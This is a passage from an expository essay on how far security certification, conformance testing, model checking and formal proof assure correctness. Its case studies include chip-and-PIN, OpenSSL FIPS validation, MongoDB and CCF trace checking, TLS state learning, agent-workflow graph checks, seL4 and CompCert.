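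Repairing a certified product can take longer than repairing an ordinary one. When NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, Infineon already had a corrected library, but to NinjaLab's knowledge the library had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation. Heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified by Germany's information security office apparently had the flaw and needed a new certificate with updated software. Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, describes how the security company NCC Group set out to reproduce the attack in late 2024.

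EUCLEAK requires physical access, expensive equipment and considerable skill, and these devices are mainly meant to stop phishing. NinjaLab therefore still considers it safer to log in with an affected YubiKey than without one.

### A gap in the chip-and-PIN specification

In the cases so far, the implementation was at fault, but the chip-and-PIN system for payment cards had a flaw even when every device followed its specification, EMV. Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues showed in *Chip and PIN is Broken* (2010) that a thief could pay with a stolen card without knowing the PIN. More than 730 million EMV cards were in circulation by early 2008.

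In an ordinary purchase in Britain, the customer types the PIN into the shop's terminal, which sends it to the card. The card compares it with the stored PIN and replies with a code for "correct" or "incorrect". This reply has no cryptographic protection, so a thief can forge it by connecting a small device between a stolen card and the terminal. The device passes on every message except the PIN. It keeps the PIN from the card and replies "correct" itself, so the terminal accepts any PIN the thief types.

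The card, the terminal and the bank each hold some of the information that could expose the fraud, but none holds enough to expose it alone.

| Party | What it has recorded | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | The reply to the PIN was "correct" | The customer knows the PIN |
| Card | No PIN arrived | The terminal used a signature or no check at all |
| Bank | The terminal reported no failure, and the card reported no PIN check | The terminal could not ask for a PIN |

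The terminal's report to the bank mainly lists possible failures. If none occurred, it does not show how the terminal checked the customer. The card's report often indicates whether a PIN check took place, but its format is specific to the issuing bank, and the terminal cannot read it. Murdoch and colleagues spent about $200 on the main parts for the attack, not counting a laptop, and tried it with several cards at a live terminal. They entered a wrong PIN, and the receipt read "Verified by PIN".

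Conformance tests of a card or terminal would have included a correct PIN and a wrong one, and the product would have passed both. The core specification had 707 pages and the testing documentation another 2,126. But the specification did not require the card's reply to be protected, so a product that left it unprotected still conformed. Conformance testing does not cover this kind of failure because it takes the specification as given. The Wi-Fi standard was later found to have a comparable gap in how devices agree on a key.

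A tester could have exposed the gap by testing the whole system against the safety property it was meant to enforce, "no payment counts as PIN-verified unless the card has accepted the PIN". One run with a device in the middle refutes that property. Murdoch and colleagues had to combine details from four books of the specification and a separate Visa manual to confirm the flaw on paper, and they settled three further points by experiment. A 1999 study had already reported that nobody could determine whether the card had checked the PIN, although it did not cover a device in the middle.

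Some in the industry objected that the system was still a success, since fraud with lost and stolen cards had fallen. Murdoch and colleagues replied that the system was meant to make a stolen card useless without the PIN, and that it no longer did so. The dispute affected customers, as in a 2009 case where a bank and an official adjudicator held a cardholder liable, relying on the words "Verified by PIN" on a receipt.

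### Assurance levels and later vulnerabilities

Four well-known failures are too few to show how often certified products fail. Janovsky and colleagues examined all 5,356 certificates listed on the Common Criteria website and used a program to match each product with entries in the US vulnerability database. They found at least one known vulnerability for 362 products, about 7 percent. Of the matching vulnerabilities, 59 percent became public after the certification date. The other 41 percent were already public, though some certified versions may have contained a patch that the documents do not mention.

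They then used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, to test whether products with stricter evaluations had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. A negative value means that products with stricter requirements tend to do better.

| Requirement | Correlation with the number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with their average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
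| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |

Assurance level had almost no correlation with the number of known vulnerabilities (−0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero). Higher levels were more clearly linked to less severe vulnerabilities. Janovsky and colleagues call this link strong, although correlations of about −0.3 leave most of the variation unexplained. They suggest that stricter requirements may prevent catastrophic bugs. The data cannot establish whether the evaluations cause the difference, because careful vendors and vendors of simpler products may also be more likely to seek a high level.

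The study also leaves out smart cards, which undergo some of the strictest evaluations. Their makers seldom report flaws to the public database, which contained only two distinct vulnerabilities for certified cards, ROCA and the flaw in the Titan key. For other products, the 7 percent figure is probably too low, since not every flaw gets an entry. Other errors raise the figure, because about one in ten of the program's product matches was wrong, and the program counted flaws in parts of a product that the evaluation had excluded.

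It can be hard to find out which certificates a flaw affects. In June 2017 a memo warned European Union members about the ROCA flaw and named two certified products. Estonia's identity card used a different certified chip with the same faulty library, so the memo did not alert its government. The government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before elections in which people could vote online with their cards. Janovsky and colleagues' program links ROCA to 16 certificates and finds another 119 that refer to those 16.

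### How a certificate ages

A certificate applies to a fixed version of a product, but people keep finding flaws in that version. OpenSSL, a free library that many programs use for encrypted connections, publishes enough information to follow this in detail. Only a separate module of the library, the FIPS provider, is validated, so a flaw elsewhere in the library does not affect the certificate.

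Version 3.1.2 of the module dates from 2023. OpenSSL (2025) announced its FIPS 140-3 validation in March 2025, and the certificate runs until 10 March 2030. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* lists 57 vulnerabilities published between the release of version 3.1.2 and August 2026. It marks six as relevant to the module, one of which affects only version 3.6. The other five are:

| Vulnerability | Problem | First fixed in | Advice to users of the module |
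|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-6237 | Checking a very large key can take a long time | 3.1.5 | Reject such keys first |
| CVE-2024-4603 | The same, for another type of key | 3.1.6 | Reject such keys first |
| CVE-2024-13176 | Timing leak in ECDSA signatures | 3.1.8 | Do not sign where an attacker can use the same data centre |
| CVE-2026-31790 | An operation for exchanging keys may leak memory contents | 3.5.6 | Check the other party's key first |
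| CVE-2026-42770 | The module skips part of a check on the other party's key | 3.5.7 | Compare both parties' parameters first |

The first three flaws were public before NIST issued the certificate. By then, a fixed version was available to download, but it had no certificate. A company that must use validated cryptography had to keep version 3.1.2 and follow the advice in the last column. The certificate does not cover whether the company follows that advice.

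Certifying a new version takes a long time. OpenSSL 3.5 was released in April 2025. OpenSSL (2025) submitted version 3.5.4 in October of that year, after its algorithms had passed NIST's tests and a laboratory had reviewed it. Hurst (2026) reports in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* that the certificate followed in November 2026, 19 months after the release of 3.5. It now lists version 3.5.9, which contains the fixes for all five vulnerabilities. Vendors still have to build the new module into their products. Some products contain their own copy of OpenSSL, which isn't updated when the computer's library is.

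A certificate can also end for reasons unrelated to any flaw. Ivezic (2026) explains in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* that all certificates under the older standard FIPS 140-2 moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026, including those for OpenSSL 3.0.8 and 3.0.9. A product with an active certificate can still have known flaws. According to its entry in sec-certs, a public database of certificates, the *SUSE Linux Enterprise OpenSSL 3 Cryptographic Module* has an active certificate until November 2030, and an automatic search has already linked the module to possible known vulnerabilities.

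The validation's scope also affects the count in OpenSSL's list, which marks two older vulnerabilities as irrelevant to the module because they occur only on processor types that the validation did not include. A customer who runs the same code on such a processor is still vulnerable.

Under Common Criteria, vendors can make small changes to a certified product without repeating the whole evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 reports on such updates to products with known vulnerabilities. One vendor took three years to fix three flaws that had been public before the original certification. Another left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual so that users would keep it switched off. Several vendors argued that a flaw was outside the certificate's scope and gave their reasons only in a confidential document.

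### What evaluations catch before release

The best argument for evaluations is that they reliably catch many ordinary mistakes. Hash functions mix their input so thoroughly that one wrong constant changes the result for practically every message. A single comparison with the correct answer exposes the mistake, and the vendor must fix it before the product can be certified. This is why the flaws that survived in CoreCrypto and Infineon's chips were unusual ones that appeared only for enormous messages, across many keys or in timing measurements.

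Evaluations also require vendors to protect against attacks that customers could not test for themselves. The researchers who broke the Titan key noted that directly attacking a protected commercial chip is usually very hard if the attacker can see only its inputs and outputs. They first used public certification reports to find a similar chip over which they had more control. In the Minerva case, researchers also used certification documents to find the probable cause.

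Laboratories seldom publish the faults that vendors correct during an evaluation, so it is difficult to say how many flaws evaluators catch before release. The public record consists mainly of products that passed, so it shows the failures of certification more clearly than its successes. Janovsky and colleagues also see a conflict of interest, since vendors pay the laboratories that judge their products. They recommend automating at least some of the tests and publishing the results, which would let others repeat the tests.

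## What model checking adds, and how models are tied to code

The laboratories that tested Apple's hash functions missed an endless loop because none of their messages was long enough to trigger it. Model checking removes the need to choose inputs. A model checker is a program that takes a description of a system, called a model, and works out every state the model can reach. It looks for a violation of a stated property. If the search finishes without finding one, the model has the property in runs of any length. Whether the product has it too depends on how closely the model matches the code.

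### Searching every reachable state

A model consists of variables, one or more start states, and a next-state relation, which gives the possible successors of each state. The basic search works as follows:

1. Record the start states as visited and put them in a queue.
2. Take the first state from the queue and compute all its successors.
3. Check the property at each successor and on the step that leads there. If it fails, follow the path back to a start state and report it as a counterexample.
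4. Add any successor that is new to the record and to the queue.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

States near the start enter the queue before more distant ones, so the reported counterexample is as short as possible.

A model of the gate that opens after 20 consecutive refusals needs two variables, the mode (Locked or Approved) and the number of refusals in a row. Each of its 22 states accepts two inputs, which makes 44 transitions. The model checker searches for an execution in Locked and finds a trace of 21 runs, the last of which executes. If the programmer repairs the gate so that it keeps refusing, the search covers the same 44 transitions and finds no such execution, which proves the invariant for the model.

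A black-box suite guaranteed to expose this fault has about 3.1 million tests. A model checker needs far less work because it has access to the internal state. After five refusals and an approval, the search reaches Approved with the counter back at zero, a state it has already visited, so it stops following that path. A black-box tester sees only that the gate accepted an approval, and has to test what follows because the five refusals might still affect the gate. A model checker takes only a moment even for the gate that sticks open after its thousandth execution, where a complete black-box suite would be far too large to run.

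The model has to include the counter, however. The counter exists only in the program, so an engineer who writes the model from the gate's table leaves it out and gets two states and four transitions. The search then correctly finds that the invariant holds for this model.

### Loops on which nothing good happens

A model checker can also refute liveness properties, which no finite trace can violate. An infinite run of a model with finitely many states must revisit some state. So if a run can avoid the required event forever, the model contains a path to a loop on which the event never happens. The checker reports the path and the loop, which together describe an infinite run.

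*Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) describes the usual way to find such loops. The engineer, or a translation program, expresses the forbidden runs as a second, small machine. For "done follows every started", this machine picks one "started" and from then on permits everything except "done". The checker runs the model and the small machine side by side, so each combined state is a pair of their states. A reachable loop of these pairs in which the small machine has already picked its "started" is a counterexample, because "done" never follows. The gate that sends "working" every second forever, which no silence timeout can catch, has a one-step loop of this kind.

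Some loops in the model are not design faults. If the gate sends its payment order over a network that may lose any message, the model contains the loop "send, lose, send, lose", in which the payment never finishes. The engineer therefore sets the checker to ignore loops that violate a fairness assumption. Here the assumption is that if an order is in transit infinitely often, the network delivers one infinitely often.

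A weaker version of the assumption requires a step to happen eventually only if it stays possible without interruption. This doesn't exclude the loop, because each loss makes delivery temporarily impossible. In TLA+, a widely used modelling language, a model may also stop at any point, so even a correct gate fails the "eventually done" check until the engineer adds a fairness assumption. But if that assumption is too strong, it excludes loops that occur in practice, and the checker will then pass a design that hangs.

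### Too many states to search

The number of states multiplies when a system has several parts. Five independent copies of the 22-state gate have about 5.2 million combined states, and ten copies have about 27 trillion. At a million states a minute, searching the 27 trillion would take about 50 years. Engineers call this state explosion, and it forces them to leave detail out of their models.

Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer, who worked at MongoDB, modelled the company's database, which runs on a group of servers (*eXtreme Modelling in Practice*, 2020). Making the model more realistic in a few respects increased it from 42,034 states to 371,368 and lengthened the search from two seconds to 14 minutes. Even then, the model covered only three servers, three election terms and logs of at most three entries.

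A search cannot find a fault outside such limits. The violation in the faulty gate takes 21 steps to reach, so a search that stops after 20 finds nothing. A limit on the number of participants has the same effect. Suppose a payment needs the approval of a majority of the directors, and the programmer wrote "at least two". With three directors, two are a majority, so a search of every possible run finds no violation. With four directors, a majority is three, but the gate still allows the payment after two approvals.

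Instead of searching exhaustively, engineers can use simulation, in which the checker follows random paths through the model for a set time. Simulation reaches much longer runs than an exhaustive search can, but it checks only a sample of them. As with random testing, finding no violation doesn't show that none exists.

### MongoDB's two attempts to connect model and code

Let M be the set of runs that the model permits, I the set that the implementation can produce, and P the set that the property allows. Model checking establishes M ⊆ P. If I ⊆ M also holds, then I ⊆ P, and the implementation satisfies the property. But a tester observes only a finite set T of the implementation's runs and can check only T ⊆ M. Testing the code against the model is therefore conformance testing again, with the model as the specification.

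Davis and colleagues tried two ways of tying a model to code, on two products. One was to record traces from the MongoDB database and check them against a model. In each group of MongoDB servers, a leader accepts changes and the others copy its log. A change counts as committed once a majority has copied it, and the servers must never undo a committed change. A 345-line TLA+ model described how the servers learn which changes are committed, and the model checker TLC had found no violation in it.

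The engineers added code that logged a server's role, its election term, its log and the newest entry it knew to be committed. A script merged the records of all servers into one sequence of states, and TLC checked whether the model permitted that sequence. Recording the states was hard, and the engineers took about a month to find places in the code where the logging worked. A server had to log each change before any other server could react to it, or the merged trace would show effects before their causes. Reading the log also required several locks, and taking them in the wrong order could freeze the server.

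Mismatches between the traces and the model then appeared almost immediately. The database counted new servers towards the majority while they were still copying the existing data, although their copies were not yet durable. MongoDB knew about this flaw, but the model described the correct behaviour, so the check of one trace stopped after four steps and left more than 2,600 steps unchecked. Other mismatches came from simplifications in the model, which allowed only one leader at a time, for example, while the real protocol briefly allows two. The engineers avoided tests with two leaders, added or changed 252 lines of the model and let the script fill in log entries that some servers had never copied. They worried that a mistake in the script could hide a real fault.

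The engineers checked the traces of five of the 423 handwritten tests, and only one passed. They gave up after ten weeks because they expected each further model to take nearly as much work as the first.

The other attempt generated tests from a model. MongoDB Realm Sync lets devices change data while offline and merges the changes later. MongoDB was rewriting the server in Go while the devices kept the old C++ code, and both had to resolve conflicts identically. The hardest rules concerned six operations on lists, such as inserting or moving an element. An engineer translated these rules, about 1,000 lines of C++, into TLA+ almost line by line.

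TLC found that merging a swap with a move never terminated. The C++ code had the same fault, although the product was mature and had undergone extensive random testing. MongoDB dropped the swap operation from the new server. For the remaining five operations, the engineers turned every case that TLC had explored into a test with an expected result. In each case, three devices each made one change to a list of three elements. The C++ code passed all 4,913 tests.

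| Tests of the merge rules | Branches covered, out of 86 |
|---|---|
| 36 handwritten tests | 18 |
| Random testing, about 8 million executions | 79 |
| 4,913 tests generated from the model | 86 |

The work took one engineer four weeks. Davis and colleagues conclude that the two implementations of these rules always agree on well-formed inputs. The tests support this only if longer lists behave like lists of three elements. That is plausible for rules that mostly compare two positions, but covering every branch doesn't prove it. And because the model was a copy of the C++ code, a mistake in the code would also appear in the expected results. TLC could catch such a mistake only if it left the devices with different lists, so a rule that emptied the list after every conflict would have passed.

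Test generation succeeded because the merge rules are a self-contained function that always gives the same output for the same inputs, and the model matches the code closely. The database has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and many threads, and elections can happen at any time. Most of this was deliberately left out of its model. Davis and colleagues think trace checking is practical only if engineers write the model with that use in mind.

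### Six faults in Microsoft's ledger software

Microsoft later made trace checking work on a similar protocol. Its Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) runs ledgers that organisations can share without trusting each other or the operators of the machines. The nodes elect a leader and copy its log, using a modified version of the published Raft protocol. In *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) describe how they modelled this protocol in TLA+ and connected the model to the existing C++ code.

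They avoided several of MongoDB's difficulties. Their test program ran the nodes in a fixed order with a single clock and replaced unrelated parts of the software with stand-ins. The nodes logged only what was easy to record, such as the length of a log but not its contents, and TLC worked out the missing values. If C is the set of all runs consistent with the record, the trace passes when

C ∩ M ≠ ∅,

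that is, when at least one permitted run would explain the record. This condition gets easier to meet as the nodes log less, so a pass on a sparse record is weaker evidence. Howard and colleagues also let the checker combine two steps of the model into one where the code does both at once.

In their view, MongoDB's attempt ran into trouble because it did not use these techniques. Size probably mattered as well, since CCF's protocol code has about 2,200 lines and MongoDB's has tens of thousands. Even so, CCF's first model took about two engineer-months to connect to the code, partly because the engineers had to extend TLC. A second, simpler model took about a week.

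The work uncovered six serious faults in the protocol before they affected any customer:

| Fault | Consequence | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Votes counted across old and new membership lists together | Two leaders at once | Exhaustive search of the model |
| Leader commits entries from an earlier term too soon | Loss of committed entries | Comparing code and model by hand |
| Leader treats a follower's rejection as progress | Entries committed without a majority | Trace checking, then simulation |
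| Follower deletes entries after outdated messages | Loss of committed entries | Trace checking |
| Follower acknowledges more entries than it received | Leader may count incompatible entries | Trace checking |
| Departing node stops responding too early | Network can never make progress again | Simulation, after making the model more realistic |

The first fault took 48 hours to find on a 128-core machine. It had done no harm in production because the operators always added or removed nodes one at a time. Years of trouble-free use were therefore not evidence that the vote counting was correct, and adding or removing several nodes at once could have produced two leaders.

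The fourth fault shows most clearly what a model adds to a test suite. Existing tests had triggered it but still passed, because they checked only certain moments in each run. Trace checking compares every logged step with the model, so it found the fault in runs the team already had.

The engineers needed both methods for the third fault. Trace checking showed that a number that never decreased in the model could decrease in the code. The difference looked harmless. They changed one line of the model to match the code, and simulation then found a 34-state path to a violation of a main safety property. A 150-line test based on that path confirmed the fault in the real program. If they had corrected the code to match the model straight away, they would have removed the fault without learning that it was dangerous.

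The second fault also shows that passing a test suite is weak evidence that a repair is correct. The first fix passed all existing tests and a new one, and the team adopted it. Months later, after the engineers had made the model more detailed, simulation showed that the fix itself violated safety.

Searches of the model covered about a hundred million states, while the tests covered roughly ten thousand at most. But the exhaustive searches needed tight limits on terms, requests and membership changes, and trace checking covers only the runs that the tests produce. The C++ code can therefore still do something wrong in a situation that no test creates, even if the model is correct and every recorded trace passes.

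### Learning the model from tests

Both companies had the source code. A buyer who has only the product cannot write a faithful model of it, but may be able to infer one. Peled and colleagues proposed a method that they call black-box checking. It needs the same assumptions as the W-method: a deterministic product, a known list of inputs, a reliable reset and an upper limit n on the number of states. The method repeats three steps:

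1. A learning algorithm sends input sequences to the product and builds the smallest machine that explains the responses.
2. A model checker searches this machine for a violation. If it finds one, the tester tries the same inputs on the product. Either the product misbehaves too, which is a real fault, or its response differs from the prediction and the learner corrects the machine.
3. If the machine has no violation, the tester compares it with the product by means of W-method suites, first assuming no extra states, then one, and so on up to n. Any difference goes back to the learner. If there is none, the product has the property.

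A limit on the number of states makes even a liveness property testable. Suppose the gate has at most 30 states and a client keeps asking for its status. If the gate answers "working" more than 30 times in a row, it must have returned to an earlier state. Because the gate is deterministic, it will then give the same answer forever if the client only asks for its status. Without the limit, the tester can conclude only that the gate either hangs or has more states than the number of times it repeated the answer.

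Learning a model can still require as many tests as black-box testing. For the gate that opens after 20 refusals, the learner quickly arrives at the correct two-state table, and the model checker finds no fault in it. The comparison in step 3 then has to go through up to 3.1 million tests before one of them contains 21 runs in a row. Peled and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case, because the product may contain a combination lock. They also show that such cases are rare among machines with randomly chosen transitions. In almost all of these machines, the number of inputs needed to find a fault grows only moderately with the size of the machine. But programs are not random machines, and ordinary code such as a retry counter behaves like a combination lock.

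Recent results support using black-box checking to find faults rather than to rule them out. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues tested it on 77 models of real protocol software and controllers in *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (2026). Most earlier users had run the model checker only once, on the final learned machine. Checking every intermediate machine as well, as Peled and colleagues had proposed, exposed violations with 3 percent of the queries needed to learn the complete model. In a set of difficult industrial benchmarks, where the full model sometimes could not be learned, the method found 96 percent of the violations of safety properties.

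To save time, Pellen and colleagues tested simulations of the products; they estimate that the same experiments on real ones would have taken decades. The simulated protocols came from models that other researchers had learned earlier. Any fault that the earlier learning missed is therefore absent from the benchmark, and the 3 percent figure does not account for such faults. Pellen and colleagues left out liveness properties because a guessed limit on the number of states is dangerous if too low and makes the method slow if too high.

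### Extra paths in TLS software

TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections. Before any data flows, the client and server agree on keys through a fixed exchange of messages called a handshake. Each side then announces that it is switching to encryption and sends a checksum of the whole handshake. If a program accepts these messages in the wrong order, an attacker may be able to skip a protection.

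In 2015, de Ruiter and Poll, in *Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations*, learned the state machines of nine TLS implementations, which took from a few minutes to just over eight hours for each version they examined. They inspected the resulting diagrams by eye, without a model checker, and looked for superfluous states and for more than one path to the exchange of data. Three implementations had new security flaws:

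- In Java's TLS library, a client could leave out the announcement that it was switching to encryption. The server completed the handshake anyway and then accepted unencrypted data.
- In GnuTLS, a "heartbeat" message, which normally just keeps a connection alive, erased the record of the handshake so far. The final checksum then no longer protected the earlier messages.
- In OpenSSL, an extra announcement after the handshake made both directions use the same keys.

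An ordinary test of the Java library would have passed, because a correct client always sends the announcement. The flaw is a bypass within the protocol, like the one in libssh, and the learner found it by sending messages in orders that no correct client would use. Beurdouche and colleagues found the same flaw independently, using tests derived from a reference state machine that they had built by hand. Their paper, *A messy state of the union*, reports unexpected transitions in many popular TLS implementations. Some of these transitions had stayed hidden for years.

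For the comparison in step 3, de Ruiter and Poll allowed for only two more states than the learner had found. They acknowledge that they would miss a backdoor that opens after someone sends a particular message 100 times. They also saved many tests by ending each sequence once the server closed the connection, which further assumes that a closed connection stays closed. For one version of GnuTLS, this cut the comparison tests from 68,578 to 4,126 and the total time from over four hours to 27 minutes.

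In *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines*, Maehren, Erinola and colleagues (2025) applied the method to live internet servers, which researchers cannot restart at will as they can a program in a laboratory. They began with 7,337 domains whose owners invite security research and obtained models for 1,304. At 11 domains, an attacker could bypass the final checksum that protects the handshake. The researchers traced this to a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, which handles traffic in front of web servers. Two other domains leaked information about encrypted data through their responses to malformed messages.

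The learner assumes that a server is deterministic, but servers on the internet do not always behave that way. Several machines with different software may answer under one name, and the learner can mistake a slow reply for no reply. When answers varied, Maehren and colleagues repeated the sequence seven times and used the most common answer. This lets the learner finish, but a server that misbehaves in two of seven attempts then looks correct. The model also misses any flaw that only messages outside the learner's set can trigger, and each message added to that set makes learning slower.

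### Workflow graphs of AI agents

Some software for AI agents contains a model that a program can read directly. In frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI, developers describe an agent as a graph. The nodes are steps, such as a language model call, a tool call or a human decision, and the edges show which step may follow which. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts this graph from four frameworks and searches it before the agent runs.

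One of Agentproof's checks looks for paths that reach a sensitive tool without a human decision. The developer lists the sensitive tools, such as one that sends payments. Agentproof then removes every node where a person decides and searches the rest of the graph from the start. If it can still reach a payment, it reports the path as a bypass. If it can't, every path to a payment in the graph passes through a person. A test would find the same bypass only if the agent took that path, which a language model might rarely choose.

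This check alone doesn't establish the approval gate's invariant. Suppose a workflow has a person review an invoice, pays it, and then loops back to pay the next one without another review. Every path to a payment still passes through the first review, so the check succeeds. Agentproof also has a language for rules about the order of events, and one kind of rule reports a violation if two payments happen without a review between them. Together, the check and the rule require a review before the first payment and another before each later one.

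The same kind of rule can mislead when a developer uses it by itself. Xavier and colleagues give an example labelled "deploy approval", which requires an approval after each deployment of software. By their definition, an agent violates the rule only if it deploys a second time without an approval in between, so an agent that deploys once and never gets an approval complies. Like a deadline, this definition replaces "eventually" with a safety property, but it sets no limit on how long the approval may take.

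Xavier and colleagues evaluated the tool on 18 workflows they wrote themselves, with typical mistakes included. Agentproof found structural defects in five of them, such as a step with no successor or a loop with no exit, and ten of the 18 had no step for a person. Because the workflows were written for the evaluation, these counts don't measure how common such defects are in practice. The search also found a missing review that ten random runs of the same workflow had not exposed. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes, while the 18 workflows had 12 nodes at most. State explosion is hardly a problem here, because the graph leaves out all data.

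Because the graph leaves out the data, the search treats every branch as possible and can report a path that the agent would never take. The search also can't distinguish approval from refusal at a human review step. If the workflow continues to the payment after a refusal, the bypass check still succeeds because the path includes the review. The graph doesn't show what a language model will write, such as the account number in a payment order. If a framework lets the agent change its own workflow while it runs, the developer has to repeat the checks on the new graph.

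The extraction can also go wrong. It reproduced all nodes and edges correctly on 27 small examples, but Xavier and colleagues have not measured its accuracy on developers' own projects. For LangGraph, it recognises a human decision by the word "human" in the step's name. A review step called "manager_approval" would therefore cause a false alarm. A step called "humanize_text", in which a language model polishes an email, could count as a human decision, and Agentproof would then report a human decision before every payment that follows it. The graph also contains only the tools that developers declare. If another step's code sends money through a library, as the bank's scheduled payments might, that payment is missing from the graph and the search cannot find it.

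## What formal proof covers, and where proved systems failed

A search with three directors misses a fault that appears only with four. A formal proof can cover any number of directors, because it replaces the search through states with an argument about a single step. A proof can also be about the code itself, which removes the need for tests that compare the code with a model.

### One step that stands for every run

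Suppose the approval gate serves any number of users, and an approval for one user allows only that user's next action. Each user has their own mode, Locked or Approved, and their own note like the one we kept beside the single gate. A user's note reads "fresh" only if an approval for that user has arrived since their last execution. We want to prove J, the claim that every user whose mode is Approved has a note that reads "fresh".

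1. At the start every user is Locked, so J holds.
2. Suppose J holds and one input arrives for user u. As with the single gate, an approval or an execution sets u's mode and note together, and a refused run changes neither. Other users keep their modes and notes. So J still holds.
3. The gate executes only for users in Approved, and by J their notes read "fresh". So every execution has its own approval.

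In symbols, the first two parts are

Init ⇒ J and J ∧ Next ⇒ J′,

where Init describes the start, Next describes one step, and J′ is J after that step. A claim that meets both conditions is an inductive invariant. It holds after any number of steps, and the argument never mentions how many users there are.

This proof fails for the gate that sticks open after its thousandth execution. J holds in the state where the count is 1,000, the user is Locked and the note reads "used", but a run still executes. Part 3 is therefore false, and a proof checker rejects it without anyone running the gate a thousand times. A proof for the program that accepts "at least two" directors as a majority would also fail, because it would need 2 > n/2 for every number of directors n.

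Finding J is the difficult part. The requirement itself, "every execution so far had a fresh approval", is true in every state the gate can reach, but it is not inductive. It also holds in a state where a user is Approved with a note that reads "used", and the next run from there would violate it. The gate never reaches that state, but the proof needs J to rule it out. A failed proof is therefore less informative than a model checker's counterexample. It doesn't show that the program is wrong, since the engineer may only have chosen too weak a J.

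### What the theorem depends on

The theorem about the gate is true, and a bank that installs the gate can still lose money in several ways:

- The specification may not express what the bank wants. Suppose a manager approves one payment, and the network delivers the approval twice, the second time after the payment. The second copy sets the note to "fresh", so the gate can pay again. J holds throughout, although the manager approved only once.
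- The model of the environment may be wrong. The proof assumes that the gate finishes one input before it starts the next. If two threads can check the same approval at once, the real gate takes steps that Next does not contain.
- Code around the proved part may be faulty. If the program that receives messages confuses two users, it passes the wrong u to a correct gate.
- The proof checker, or the software that runs it, may accept a proof that is wrong.

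seL4, a microkernel, is a well-documented example of how to state such dependencies. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with each other. Its developers proved that the C code follows its specification, and on some types of processor they extended the proof to the binary code, which removes the need to trust the compiler. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains.

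| Assumption | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on ARM processors, for entering and leaving the kernel and reaching the hardware |
| Boot code is correct | About 1,200 lines that put the kernel into its starting state |
| The hardware behaves as modelled | Includes tampering, overheating and cosmic rays |
| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | The proof leaves these mechanisms out |
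| No other device overwrites the kernel's memory | Drivers for devices with direct memory access need a proof of their own |
| The model contains every channel through which secrets can leak | Applies only to the confidentiality proof |

The boot code corresponds to Init in the gate's proof, so if it leaves the kernel in a bad state, the induction has no valid starting point. The developers know the last assumption is false, because the model omits timing. Such a proof would not have ruled out a timing leak like the one in Infineon's chips.

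A list like this is useful only if it is complete. According to *Which code is verified?*, a discussion on seL4's forum, the developers listed the kernel's entry points once by hand. The whole proof fails unless everything those entry points call has either a proof or an explicit assumption. The prover therefore catches a forgotten function, whereas a test suite still passes if someone forgets to test a route. For virtual memory, however, the developers had to work out the necessary conditions themselves, and they acknowledge that they could have missed one. The seL4 project also warns that some properties are available only on certain platforms and configurations, and that users may expect behaviour that no proved property covers.

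The developers consider the proof checker, Isabelle/HOL, much less likely to cause problems than the assumptions in the table, because its design requires people to trust only a small amount of code.

### Random programs against a proved compiler

A compiler translates a program into processor instructions, and a compiler bug can break a correct program. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues present Csmith, a tool they built to generate random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their results.

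Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, both widely used. Every compiler crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another. The commercial ones did both within a few hours of testing. They concluded that fixed test suites, the main method of testing compilers, "are an inadequate mechanism for quality control". Commercial suites mainly check conformance to the language standard. Their tool, Csmith, targets the middle part of a compiler, which rewrites programs to make them faster, but it is poor at finding gaps in conformance.

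CompCert is a C compiler whose middle part has a machine-checked proof. The first errors that Csmith found in it were six mistranslations in the front end, which had no proof at the time. In one of them, the compiler treated −1 as an unsigned number and concluded that it was greater than a value that can only be 0 or 1. Two other bugs made CompCert write a number that did not fit into a 16-bit field of a processor instruction, because its formal description of the processor left out the limit. The assembler, which processes CompCert's output, caught the mistake, as the developers had expected.

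Yang and colleagues searched for about six years of processor time and found no errors in CompCert's proved middle part, where all the other compilers they tested had some. By early 2011, CompCert's developers had extended the proof to part of the front end, and the version then in development was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find a mistranslation.

This is a test result, so it is limited to the programs tested. Csmith generated none with floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the search could not have exposed faults in how CompCert handles them. But the same programs exposed faults in the other compilers, so the comparison is good evidence that the proof removed errors of this kind.

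### Sixteen bugs at the edges of proved systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers. Each had a machine-checked proof. The researchers found the bugs by reading and testing the code.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
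|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and clients | 11 | A server deleted its old saved state before it had safely written the new one |
| Specification | 2 | Nothing required a server to execute each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Implementation of the proved protocol | 0 | |

Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the proved systems, though they specifically looked for them during more than eight months of work. In four unverified systems, 12 of the 555 bugs reported over one year were protocol bugs. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are larger and have many more users. They attribute the absence of protocol bugs in the proved systems to redundancy, since a proved component violates its property only if a programmer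 makes a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or the tools, happens to hide the first.

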